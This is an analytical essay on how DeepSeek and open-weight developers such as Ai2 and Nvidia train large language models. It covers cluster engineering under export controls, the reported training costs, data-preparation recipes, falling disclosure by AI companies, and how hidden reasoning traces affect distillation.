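DeepSeek trained its V2 and V3 models, both released in 2024, on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Those rules reduced the bandwidth of the H800's links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The network between servers had roughly a quarter of the usable speed of those reduced links.

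V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token, plus one that every token uses. This greatly reduces computation. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But the experts are on different servers, so token data has to be sent between them.

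If a token's eight experts were on eight servers, the chip holding the token would have to send it over the slow network eight times. DeepSeek spreads the experts over eight servers, 32 on each, and limits each token to experts on at most four of them. The chip then sends at most four copies over the network, and the faster links inside each server carry them to the right chips. This halves the worst-case traffic, though the model can't always use the experts it would otherwise have picked.

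Sending tokens still took about as long as calculating with them, so a chip that did one after the other would have spent about half its time without calculating. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, gives each chip two batches of data, so that it can calculate for one while exchanging data for the other. One batch moves forward through the model to produce predictions while the other moves backward to produce corrections. This requires each chip to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. Gaps in the schedule still left the chips idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step.

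Moving data also takes up part of the chip. DeepSeek wrote its own communication code, which reserves 20 of each H800's processing units to send tokens over the network, forward them inside the server and receive them. The code shifts capacity between these jobs as the load changes. Some of it uses PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips, to keep data transfers from interfering with calculations.

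V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which halves the memory they need and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values. Developers usually rescale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits, but then one very large number can make the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek rescales each group of 128 numbers separately (for the model's weights, each block of 128 by 128), so an outlier affects only the numbers in its own group.

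A second problem was that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the total to a part of the chip that adds more precisely after every 128 products. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, in which the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

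A model looks back at all the earlier tokens to write the next one, and it normally stores two sets of numbers for each, the keys and values, to avoid calculating them again. Multi-head latent attention stores one much shorter set and rebuilds the keys and values from it. V3 keeps 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, at two bytes each:

576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

Llama 3.1 405B needs 516,096 bytes per token. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes and Llama about 52.

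Surprisingly little of this work was a response to the export rules. American companies also have slow networks between servers and want to use less memory. The clearest effect of the reduced links between chips was that DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism, a method that splits a single calculation across several chips and needs very fast links between them.

### What $5.576 million leaves out

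DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs for 2.788 million GPU-hours. Pretraining took 2.664 million of these, training on longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

The DeepSeek-V3 technical report states that the $5.576 million training cost excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, so it also doesn't include salaries or reflect what DeepSeek paid for the cluster. Cunningham thinks a final run may take a fifth or less of the compute used in a model's whole development. If that holds for V3, its development used at least about $28 million worth of compute, but DeepSeek hasn't published the actual share. Comparing the $5.576 million with a leading developer's entire budget would therefore greatly exaggerate how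 much cheaper replication is.

The pretraining figure may also omit time lost to failures. The report gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion:

180,000 × 14.8 = 2,664,000

This is the cluster's normal speed multiplied by the amount of data. Any omission is probably small. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 2,048 chips would lose a chip about once a day. With a checkpoint every five minutes and a ten-minute restart, that would waste less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a loss spike. That is a good result, but at this size DeepSeek didn't need most of the skills that a cluster of 100,000 chips requires.

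In February 2025 DeepSeek released much of the code behind V3, including DualPipe, 3FS, the communication library DeepEP and the 8-bit arithmetic library DeepGEMM. Zhao and colleagues published their hardware paper in May. They had designed a network for up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000.

### V3.2 and V4

A model that compares each new token with all the earlier ones slows down as the text gets longer. DeepSeek's V3.2, from late 2025, used a quick first pass to choose which earlier tokens to compare. V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, also compresses the stored records of earlier tokens, merging every four into one in some layers and every 128 into one in others. With a million tokens of text, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% as much computation as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much memory for the earlier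 ones, according to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

V4 also drops the rule that a token's experts must sit on at most four servers, because DeepSeek had found a better way to hide the traffic. The new code divides the experts into small groups, and as soon as the tokens for one group have arrived, the chip starts calculating while the next group's tokens are still on their way. How fast the network must be follows from the model's design. For one token and one expert, V4-Pro does 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d, the expert's internal width, is 3,072. The chip can hide all the communication if its computing speed C and its network bandwidth B satisfy:

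C / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

Once the network is that fast, more bandwidth brings little benefit. A company in any country could use this result to avoid overspending on the network when designing a cluster.

V4's loss spiked more than V3's during training, and the spikes returned even after the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the process of choosing experts seemed to make worse. They found two remedies. The first is to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This slows training by about 20%, so the system does it only for a while after a spike. The second is to cap certain values at 10. DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why either works.

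A rival can copy both remedies from the report without understanding them, so they are not tacit knowledge. But DeepSeek had to discover them during its own large runs. Several years of experience, including the very stable V3 run, hadn't prepared it for every problem in training a model more than twice as large.

### Where the skill came from

Chip limits clearly shaped DeepSeek's designs, but High-Flyer was already working around slow connections in 2021, when it could still buy A100s freely, so its first lessons seem to have come from trying to save money. It is hard to know whether working under the limits gave DeepSeek skills its richer rivals lacked, as people often say, because those rivals keep their training systems secret. The V3 report claims the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model. Five months later, Zhao and colleagues claimed only that no earlier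 open-source large model had used it, which is easier to defend.

Engineering could not overcome every hardware limit. Zhao and colleagues calculated that their network would cap V3's output at about 67 tokens a second for each user, even if everything else were instantaneous. With the links in Nvidia's GB200 system, which are 18 times faster, the cap would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, but no known software technique could make up the difference.

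DeepSeek drew on its early cluster when it built the one for V3. The Fire-Flyer paper proposed that the next system have one network card per chip and a network split into separate planes, and V3's cluster has both. Nine of the 2025 hardware paper's fifteen authors had also signed the Fire-Flyer paper, so much of the same team worked on both systems and could apply what it had learned. A large cluster doesn't guarantee low model costs, however. The Fire-Flyer paper notes that ByteDance had one with more than 10,000 chips, yet Liang said in 2024 that the big Chinese internet companies had much higher model costs than DeepSeek.

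DeepSeek also relied heavily on published work. V3's training to predict several tokens at once draws on a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta. V4 uses Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters that Keller Jordan and others published in 2024 and Moonshot adapted for large models. V4's report also credits OpenAI for the idea of capping values. Anthropic's separate allegation that DeepSeek trained on Claude's answers concerns the model's behaviour, not the cluster. DeepSeek's engineers still had to make the borrowed ideas work on their hardware. Muon, for example, needs a whole table of corrections at once, but the standard way of saving memory splits the tables across chips, so the engineers had to devise another way to divide them.

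Few of the staff seem to have brought this experience from American companies. Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. A 2025 Hoover Institution study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that about a quarter of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had spent time at an American institution. They could have brought back a good deal of know-how, but they wouldn't have learned how OpenAI runs its clusters from a university post.

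I think DeepSeek's skill came mostly from its early cluster and the published literature, and the H800's limits mainly determined what the team worked on next.

### The attempt on Huawei chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. If the report is right, DeepSeek's ability to rewrite Nvidia's communication software wasn't enough to train the model on a competing chip.

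DeepSeek's methods partly explain why. It built its training around 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format that, as Cunningham points out, Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't support natively. DeepSeek could convert a finished model to another 8-bit format to run it on the 910C, but training is more sensitive to such a change. Huawei's newer 950 series supports 8-bit floating point.

By 2026 DeepSeek had tested, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, V4's method for transferring data between chips while they compute. It reports that the method made ordinary use of the model 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than a good version without it, but it released only the Nvidia code. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training, which could mean post-training. Unlike the V3 report, the V4 report has no section on the training cluster, so outsiders can't tell which chips DeepSeek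 used for pretraining.

### The leaked transcript

In July 2026 a transcript of Liang's 20 May meeting with investors began to circulate. 姚 describes it as a 42-page PDF, produced by speech recognition and tidied up by AI, that carries a warning that names and numbers may contain errors. It doesn't distinguish between speakers, so readers can't always be sure that a remark is Liang's. 姚 found no recording, though a Chinese newspaper reported that an investor in DeepSeek had vouched for the contents. DeepSeek still hadn't officially confirmed the transcript in October, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

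If the transcript is accurate, Liang considers computing power the biggest constraint and thinks the main gap with the United States is in resources, not technical know-how (Reuters, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he apparently also said that chips are the only reason DeepSeek's models aren't larger, and that he hopes to cut the gap to six or even three months with a fraction of the compute. The V4 report already puts the model's reasoning about three to six months behind the best closed models.

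Liang was speaking to investors, who would rather hear that a company needs money than that it lacks skill. In 2024 he had attributed a large part of the gap to less efficient methods. DeepSeek may have closed that part of the gap since then, or Liang may have changed his explanation to suit a different audience.

*DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Liang also said Chinese companies still depend on both Nvidia's chips and CUDA, its programming system. Buying Huawei chips isn't enough to end the dependence on CUDA, because engineers would have to rebuild tools they have spent years developing on it.

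The transcript also mentions an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang estimated were equivalent to about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cunningham considers this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models and thinks the chips could serve DeepSeek's current customers and handle much of its post-training. For training, he puts the ratio at eight to ten to one, which would make the allocation equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips.

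### What DeepSeek gave away

Other Chinese developers probably gained the most from DeepSeek's publications. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter post from early 2026, reports claims that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on the infrastructure of DeepSeek-V3 and that Zhipu built GLM-5 on V3.2. One person described colleagues who thought months of their own experiments could produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The post treats the claims about the two models as unverified and warns against concluding too much from them. Moonshot, for example, did further pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens for Kimi K2.5, as much data as DeepSeek used for the whole of V3.

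A Moonshot model now ranks highest among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, so publishing hasn't kept DeepSeek ahead of its domestic competitors. Liang apparently accepts this risk. He told the investors he wasn't worried about competitors using DeepSeek's models, because small companies lack the means to do frontier research and big ones have trouble organising it.

The publications also save others from repeating some failed experiments, which companies don't often disclose. Zhao and colleagues describe a number format that compressed network traffic well in tests. They abandoned it because encoding and decoding could add 50 to 100% to the communication time. The paper explains which hardware change would make the format practical, so a follower can skip it or wait for a better chip.

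American companies can also use these methods. They presumably have less need for the ones that compensate for slow links between chips, but latent attention and finer 8-bit scaling would save them money on any chip. When V3 came out, Nvidia had already announced that its next generation of chips would support similar scaling. The leading American companies don't publish their designs, so it isn't known how much they have taken from DeepSeek.

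### One company as evidence

DeepSeek's mostly Chinese-trained team learned enough to build V3, which is good evidence that people can learn to train large models without being taught by someone from the leading companies. It is much weaker evidence that followers can do this quickly or with little money. DeepSeek had a rich owner, 10,000 chips before the export controls, and about three and a half years between building Fire-Flyer 2 and releasing V3, advantages that a company starting now with rented chips lacks.

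The public record leaves out most failures, as the histories of copying do, because companies that bought clusters and produced nothing useful rarely write technical reports. DeepSeek also trained V3 on a cluster that was small by the leaders' standards, so its success is weak evidence that a follower could run one 50 times as large.

Companies that start later should learn faster if papers and code can replace experience. Meituan released its first model about two years after starting its LongCat team, a quicker path than DeepSeek's. This fits with DeepSeek's publications having helped, but Meituan is a large company that could also hire experienced engineers, and it hasn't published how much of its software came from others.

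## How much of data preparation and post-training can be reconstructed

DeepSeek's reports, like those of most open-weight developers, describe training methods in far more detail than training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building a 32-billion-parameter model, and Ai2 released the data, code and training logs along with the model. Outsiders don't know how closely the leading developers' methods resemble Ai2's, but those developers probably have to decide much the same things.

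### From web pages to training data

Most of Olmo 3's text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team started with 252.6 billion documents and extracted the readable text from the code around it. It then used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, repetitive text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Two-thirds of these were exact copies of others. After removing these and near-copies, the team had 9.7 billion documents, about 4% of the original number.

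The team then had to decide which documents were good. It trained a small classifier to recognise text that resembles a set of good examples, mostly chatbot conversations and answers to questions, and sorted the documents into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each. A developer that used textbooks as its examples would have kept different documents. The team also deliberately repeated the best documents. In one illustration, it drops the worst 40% and uses the top 5% seven times.

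To choose how much of each topic to include, the team trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture. For each test it fitted a formula that predicts the score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. Good sources are often small, and repeating a text too often does little good, so each source's share w has a limit:

w ≤ kN / T

Here N is the number of tokens in the source, T is the number of tokens in the whole training run, and k is the largest useful number of repeats, which the team put at about four to seven. Olmo 3's web pages about mathematics contain 34 billion tokens and T is about 6 trillion, so their share can't exceed 4% even with seven repeats, and the team used 2.6%.

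The chosen mixture contained much more science and software than the web does. It improved the average result of larger test models, although results got worse on 13 of 54 tests. Optimising for different tests produced different mixtures, so a follower that copied a leader's proportions would also copy the leader's priorities.

This search took little compute. The team's rule was to train about five tiny models per topic, or 120 models for 24 topics. Each had 30 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens, so together they would need less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the final pretraining run. A follower has little reason to steal a mixture if it can find a good one with so little compute. But the results have to hold for large models, and *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's guide to how it trained its small model SmolLM3, reports that promising results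 from small experiments sometimes don't. Intuition isn't reliable either. Scientific papers from arXiv can make small models worse, even though they look like excellent training data.

The order of the data matters too. Olmo 3 trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of the broad mixture, then on 100 billion tokens of better and more specialised data, and finally on another 100 billion that included many long documents. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar plan for Nvidia's largest model, with 15 trillion tokens chosen mainly for variety followed by 5 trillion chosen mainly for quality.

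Much of Olmo 3's specialised data was synthetic. The team tried 25 sources of mathematical data in 80 short training runs and kept five. Each standard run trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens each of the candidate data and ordinary web text. If the runs used a model with 7 billion parameters, the largest the team used to develop its recipe, together they took about 3% as much compute as the final pretraining run.

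Three of the synthetic datasets were themselves reconstructions. Other researchers had used Meta's Llama models to rewrite good web pages and code, but Llama's licence restricted how others could use the results, so the Olmo team followed the published procedures to make its own versions. In short training runs, its two mathematics datasets raised the score on the MATH benchmark by 18.5 and 8.0 points, against 16.0 and 7.0 for the originals. Its code data raised the score on a programming test by only 5.0 points, against 10.3 for the same amount of the original data. With two and a half times as much of the new code data, the gain rose to 13.5.

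### Ordinary post-training

Post-training usually begins with example answers, which teach a model the form and style of a good reply. The model then trains on preference data, pairs of answers to the same question in which one is better than the other. Ettinger and colleagues found that these pairs improved Olmo 3's reasoning beyond what the example answers could do. Reinforcement learning follows. Where a program can't check an answer, the developer may use a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers roughly as people would. Nvidia has released the reward model it used for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

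Post-training is hard to reproduce from the datasets alone. Ettinger and colleagues say that its theory is less developed than that of pretraining, so they had to run several experiments to find good settings for each base model. When training on example answers, they compared four learning rates. A developer with a different base model would have to repeat these experiments even with all of Ai2's data.

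Training a model for one skill can damage another, so developers also need ways to combine skills. After SmolLM3's preference training, Hugging Face merged the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint to preserve its ability to handle long texts, according to Weights & Biases. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models for agentic work and other fields. The main model then generated its own responses, with token-by-token guidance from the specialists.

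Nvidia also merged checkpoints at the end of pretraining. It made many candidates, varying how much of the run each covered and the order of the checkpoints, and picked one with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code.

### What the finished model shows

A follower can't work out most of these decisions from the finished model, even with the weights. The last column of the table gives an untested judgement of what each step leaves behind.

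| Step | Choice that matters | What the finished model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which sources to gather or buy | The subjects and dates it knows about, and sometimes a passage it can recite |
| Extraction | How to keep formulas and tables intact | Almost nothing |
| Deduplication | How much repetition to allow | Little, though it may recite texts it saw often |
| Quality filter | What counts as good text | Almost nothing |
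| Mixture | The share of each source | Strengths and weaknesses, but not the proportions |
| Synthetic data | Which model writes it, and with what instructions | Sometimes the habits of the model that wrote it |
| Order | When to switch to better data | Almost nothing |
| Example answers | Style, length and format | A good deal, since anyone can collect its answers |
| Preference data and reward models | What to reward | Its general tastes, but not how the developer measured them |
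| Merging | Which versions to combine | Almost nothing |

Outsiders have tried to trace which models wrote the synthetic data used to train other models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes a method that finds the words and phrases each model overuses and builds a family tree from the similarities. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from synthetic data written by OpenAI's models to data written by Google's Gemini, but Ho isn't sure how much weight the evidence deserves. Even if the method works, it identifies the model that wrote the data but not the instructions that model was given.

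But a follower only needs data that works about as well as the leader's, and the open projects give some idea of how hard that is to make.

### How near the open recipes come

Olmo 3.1 Think, the strongest version of Olmo 3, is close in performance to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size. It scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, where Qwen scored 70.9%. It scored lower than Qwen on hard science questions (57.5% against 67.3%) and on a programming benchmark (83.3% against 90.2%). Qwen 3 was by then more than half a year old, and a model of this size was never at the frontier. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Nathan Lambert wrote that fully open models had to be competitive and not just replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

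Training the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the research that produced the recipe. Ai2 also relied on other developers' models. Olmo 3's training data includes reasoning traces from Qwen and Gemini models, and quiz questions that an OpenAI model wrote from Reddit discussions.

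Hugging Face published the exact data mixtures for SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion parameters. *SmolLM3* reports that the model beats the Llama and Qwen models of its size from the previous generation and competes with some slightly larger ones. This release is useful to people who want a small model, but it provides little evidence about frontier models.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, is much better evidence. In Nvidia's own tests, it roughly matched leading Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, on reasoning and agentic work. Nvidia says it has released the training data, recipe and reinforcement-learning environments along with the weights. If so, a follower can now start from a published recipe for a model comparable to these Chinese models, which trailed the leading American ones by perhaps half a year.

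Nvidia also reports how much some of the data raised test scores. Adding its legal datasets to the training of a smaller model raised the average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6% to 74.7%. Adding synthetic questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks raised another model's score on a set of hard science questions from 30.8% to 41.9%. Part of that second gain may come from practice with the question format, so a follower that added similar questions might get a smaller improvement in ordinary use.

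Other developers can build directly on the published work. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report from another developer, cites Nvidia's pretraining and post-training datasets and its reinforcement-learning software, though a citation doesn't show how much Nvidia's work contributed. Nvidia trained its next models, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on a trillion tokens, with the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as the teacher. In March 2026 Ai2 announced Olmo Hybrid, which it describes as a fully open model with 7 billion parameters, and in October it released open software for training much larger mixture-of-experts models.

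### Seventeen small changes

Know-how can be easy to write down but hard to collect. Jonathan Frankle, a co-founder of the AI company MosaicML, gave an example in MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models*. The founders read about many ways to speed up training and combined them until they could train an image classifier four times faster than anyone had before. Frankle thought this had taken 17 different changes, each with a small gain.

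If the 17 changes were equally useful and their effects multiplied, each would have made training about 8.5% faster:

4^(1/17) ≈ 1.085

A rival that knew nine of these changes would train only about twice as fast as before. No single change would be worth much to a thief, unlike the $100 million secrets Amodei describes, which fit in a few lines of code. These changes are for training an image classifier, but data preparation for language models looks similar, with dozens of filters, thresholds and proportions that each help a little.

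Some companies have gathered scattered knowledge and published it in one place. MosaicML released a library of its methods, so a company that downloaded it didn't have to read all the papers. Hugging Face's guide similarly collects methods for language models, and includes details that research papers usually leave out, such as a bug in the code that splits the model across chips and a run that the team restarted after a trillion tokens. In the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face says that most of the decisions that matter never reach the final paper.

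In its guide, Hugging Face also describes training as learning by doing, and expects a team that trains a new model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year. That suggests the skill is tacit. But the guide also says that two or three people with enough compute could probably pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3 today, so the skill needed for that older class of model can't be very rare any more.

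### Less disclosure, but not less knowledge

Since 2023 a group of academics has scored AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of just under 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. For example, AI21 Labs gave the training compute of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The companies were especially secretive about training data and compute.

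The fall in the average exaggerates the change, because the academics rewrote the questions, made some of them harder and added four companies with low scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the average would have been about 49:

(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. In 2025, 30% of the companies the academics contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

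In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. The company said its new policies still allowed its teams to publish. If compute efficiency triples each year, keeping a method private for six months gives its owner the equivalent of about 1.7 times as much compute as a rival without it.

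A company can teach its rivals a great deal and still get a low transparency score. Only three of the 100 questions concern how the developer processed its data, while many concern matters such as how people use a model and how it affects the economy. DeepSeek scored 32, although other companies have learned a lot from its papers.

Rivals keep what they already know when a leader stops publishing. *OLMo* (2024) said that even developers of open models often documented their data too thinly for anyone to reproduce it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reported a fully open model that competed with GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's small models. Anyone can now download Olmo 3's filters and mixtures and read which candidate datasets Ai2 rejected. Public knowledge of data preparation has therefore probably grown even as the leaders have disclosed less. Private knowledge may have grown faster, but outsiders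 can't measure that.

### Working from partial information

The academics who built RoseTTAFold, the near-copy of AlphaFold 2, knew that the original predicted a protein's shape directly from groups of related protein sequences. They also knew that it used attention and that one part was designed to handle shapes consistently however they are rotated. They had to work out the rest themselves. According to Ho's notes, their final run took four weeks on 64 chips, which a university could afford.

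This is good evidence that a capable team can fill in a hidden method, but the academics had advantages that a team copying a closed language model lacks. The protein structures they needed were in a public database, and a public competition measured their accuracy against AlphaFold 2's. A team copying a closed language model has to reconstruct the data as well as the method, and no single score shows how close the copy is to the original. Ho also guesses that AlphaFold 2 made better use of its compute, so the academics may have missed some of what made it efficient.

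Leading companies may reconstruct each other's methods much faster. Ho says he has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the basic idea of reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. But Anthropic may already have been working on something similar.

Programming contests offer a more controlled comparison. For *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing, and studied when people set new records. In their model, an innovator either starts afresh or improves one component of the current best solution. Only people who can see that solution can improve it, so the model predicts that records come faster when everyone can see it.

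They tested this on 19 programming contests. In the early contests, entrants could see each other's programs from the start, but the organisers later hid the programs for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records in the open phases as in the hidden ones over the same length of time.

Yin and Wang also looked at who sets records when solutions stay hidden, using data-science competitions. If n is the number of attempts so far, their model predicts these chances of a new record:

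current record holder: proportional to 1 / ln n
everyone else: proportional to 1 / n

Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the record holder's chance is predicted to fall by half, and everyone else's by 99%. The data roughly followed this pattern, though record holders did even better than predicted. But record holders are presumably also better at the task, so their advantage may come partly from skill rather than from seeing the best solution.

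Yin and Wang suggest that the same thing happens in frontier AI, where a company can keep refining a hidden model while its rivals have to beat something they can't see, but they haven't tested this. The contests also differ from AI in that an entrant in the open phase could copy the whole winning program, which is more like getting Ai2's full release than downloading weights. The study counted every record, however small, so 2.3 times as many records doesn't mean 2.3 times as much progress.

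### What would settle the question

A developer such as Ai2 could test how much of its recipe outsiders can reconstruct before its next release. It would give three outside teams the same raw web archive and compute. One team would get only the new model's weights, a second would also get the paper and code, and the third would get all of this plus regular calls with the engineers. If the team with only the weights did as well as the others, hiding the recipe would protect very little. If the paper and code helped a lot but the calls added nothing, the important know-how would be concealed but not tacit. A large gain from the calls would point to tacit knowledge.

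The test could use a small model. At the speed Ai2 reports, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 takes about 214,000 chip-hours, or roughly $430,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Each team would need several times that for experiments.

The test still wouldn't show what the leading labs know. To show that, one of them would have to publish the complete data recipe of a model it no longer sells, perhaps one from two years ago. Ai2 and Nvidia could then check how many of the methods they had already found, and train a model with the others to see whether they improved it.

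## What a follower loses when reasoning traces are hidden

A leading AI company can keep its data recipe secret and still help its rivals train their models, because they can use the text its model writes for customers. The most useful part of that text is the reasoning trace. Since late 2024 the leading American companies have mostly hidden these traces, so a rival that wants to copy their models has only the answers and, usually, a summary of the reasoning.

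### What a trace teaches

Suppose somebody asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. Depending on the provider's policy, the customer might see any of these:

| Shown to the customer | Text |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 47 |
| Summary | Counted the multiples of 3 and of 5, then corrected for the overlap. The answer is 47. |
| Full trace | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. But 15 is on both lists, and so is 30, so some numbers count twice. There are 6 multiples of 15, and 53 − 6 = 47. Try it up to 15 only: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15 make 7, and 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. So it's 47. |

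Training on a teacher's text makes a student model more likely to produce the teacher's next word at each point. A student that sees only the answer gets one number per problem, and can learn to give that number without learning how to find it. The summary mentions an overlap, but that won't teach a student to correct for one if it can't already. The full trace splits the problem into steps that are each easy to imitate. It also shows a mistake, how it was discovered, and a test on a smaller case, all of which are useful on other problems.

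Some evidence suggests that the reasoning habits in traces matter as well as the facts. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a small model that rewrites traces before customers see them, removing self-talk and reordering the intermediate conclusions. The rewriting is meant to keep the information a human reader needs, but it consistently made the traces less useful for training student models.

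A student that has imitated some traces is also better prepared for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen successful attempts if there are some. A student that solves a problem with probability p needs this many attempts, on average, before its first success:

1 / p

If, to use invented numbers, imitating full traces raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the average number of attempts needed for a success falls from 1,000 to 10. A cruder imitation that raises p to 1 in 20 would cut the average to 20, which is nearly as good. So full traces could help a lot at the start and still make little difference by the end.

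### o1 and R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Customers saw the model's own summary of its reasoning instead of the trace. When it announced the model, OpenAI said it hid the trace partly for competitive advantage, and also for user experience and to keep an unedited trace that it could monitor. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and showed its traces in full.

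According to DeepSeek's paper, R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from the pretrained V3 model without example reasoning traces, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its traces grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps. The traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself on a few thousand tidier examples before the reinforcement learning.

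OpenAI and the American government suspected DeepSeek of distillation. Sherry's article *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work*, published in Inc. that month, collects the early claims. In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly noticed a group they believed was connected to DeepSeek moving large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence too, but wouldn't describe it, and told Inc. only that DeepSeek "may have" done so.

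Both explanations could be partly true. When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. It said it hadn't added such material on purpose, and told the reviewers that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. R1-Zero's 15.6% score already reflected anything V3 had learned from those pages, though that learning may also have made the later training work better.

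The secrecy around o1 makes distillation a less likely source of R1's reasoning, because anyone who collected o1's outputs in the ordinary way in late 2024 would have got only answers and summaries. Several other developers also built reasoning models within months, and researchers who tried DeepSeek's recipe on smaller models found that it worked. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said he couldn't be certain that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but thought the recipe was probably good enough without them. That seems right for R1's reasoning, but how much OpenAI's outputs improved V3 is still unclear.

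Hiding o1's traces therefore can't have protected OpenAI for long. Even if reading them would have let DeepSeek match o1 on the day it appeared, hiding them delayed DeepSeek by only four months.

### What the allegations cover

The allegations have since grown beyond R1. In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

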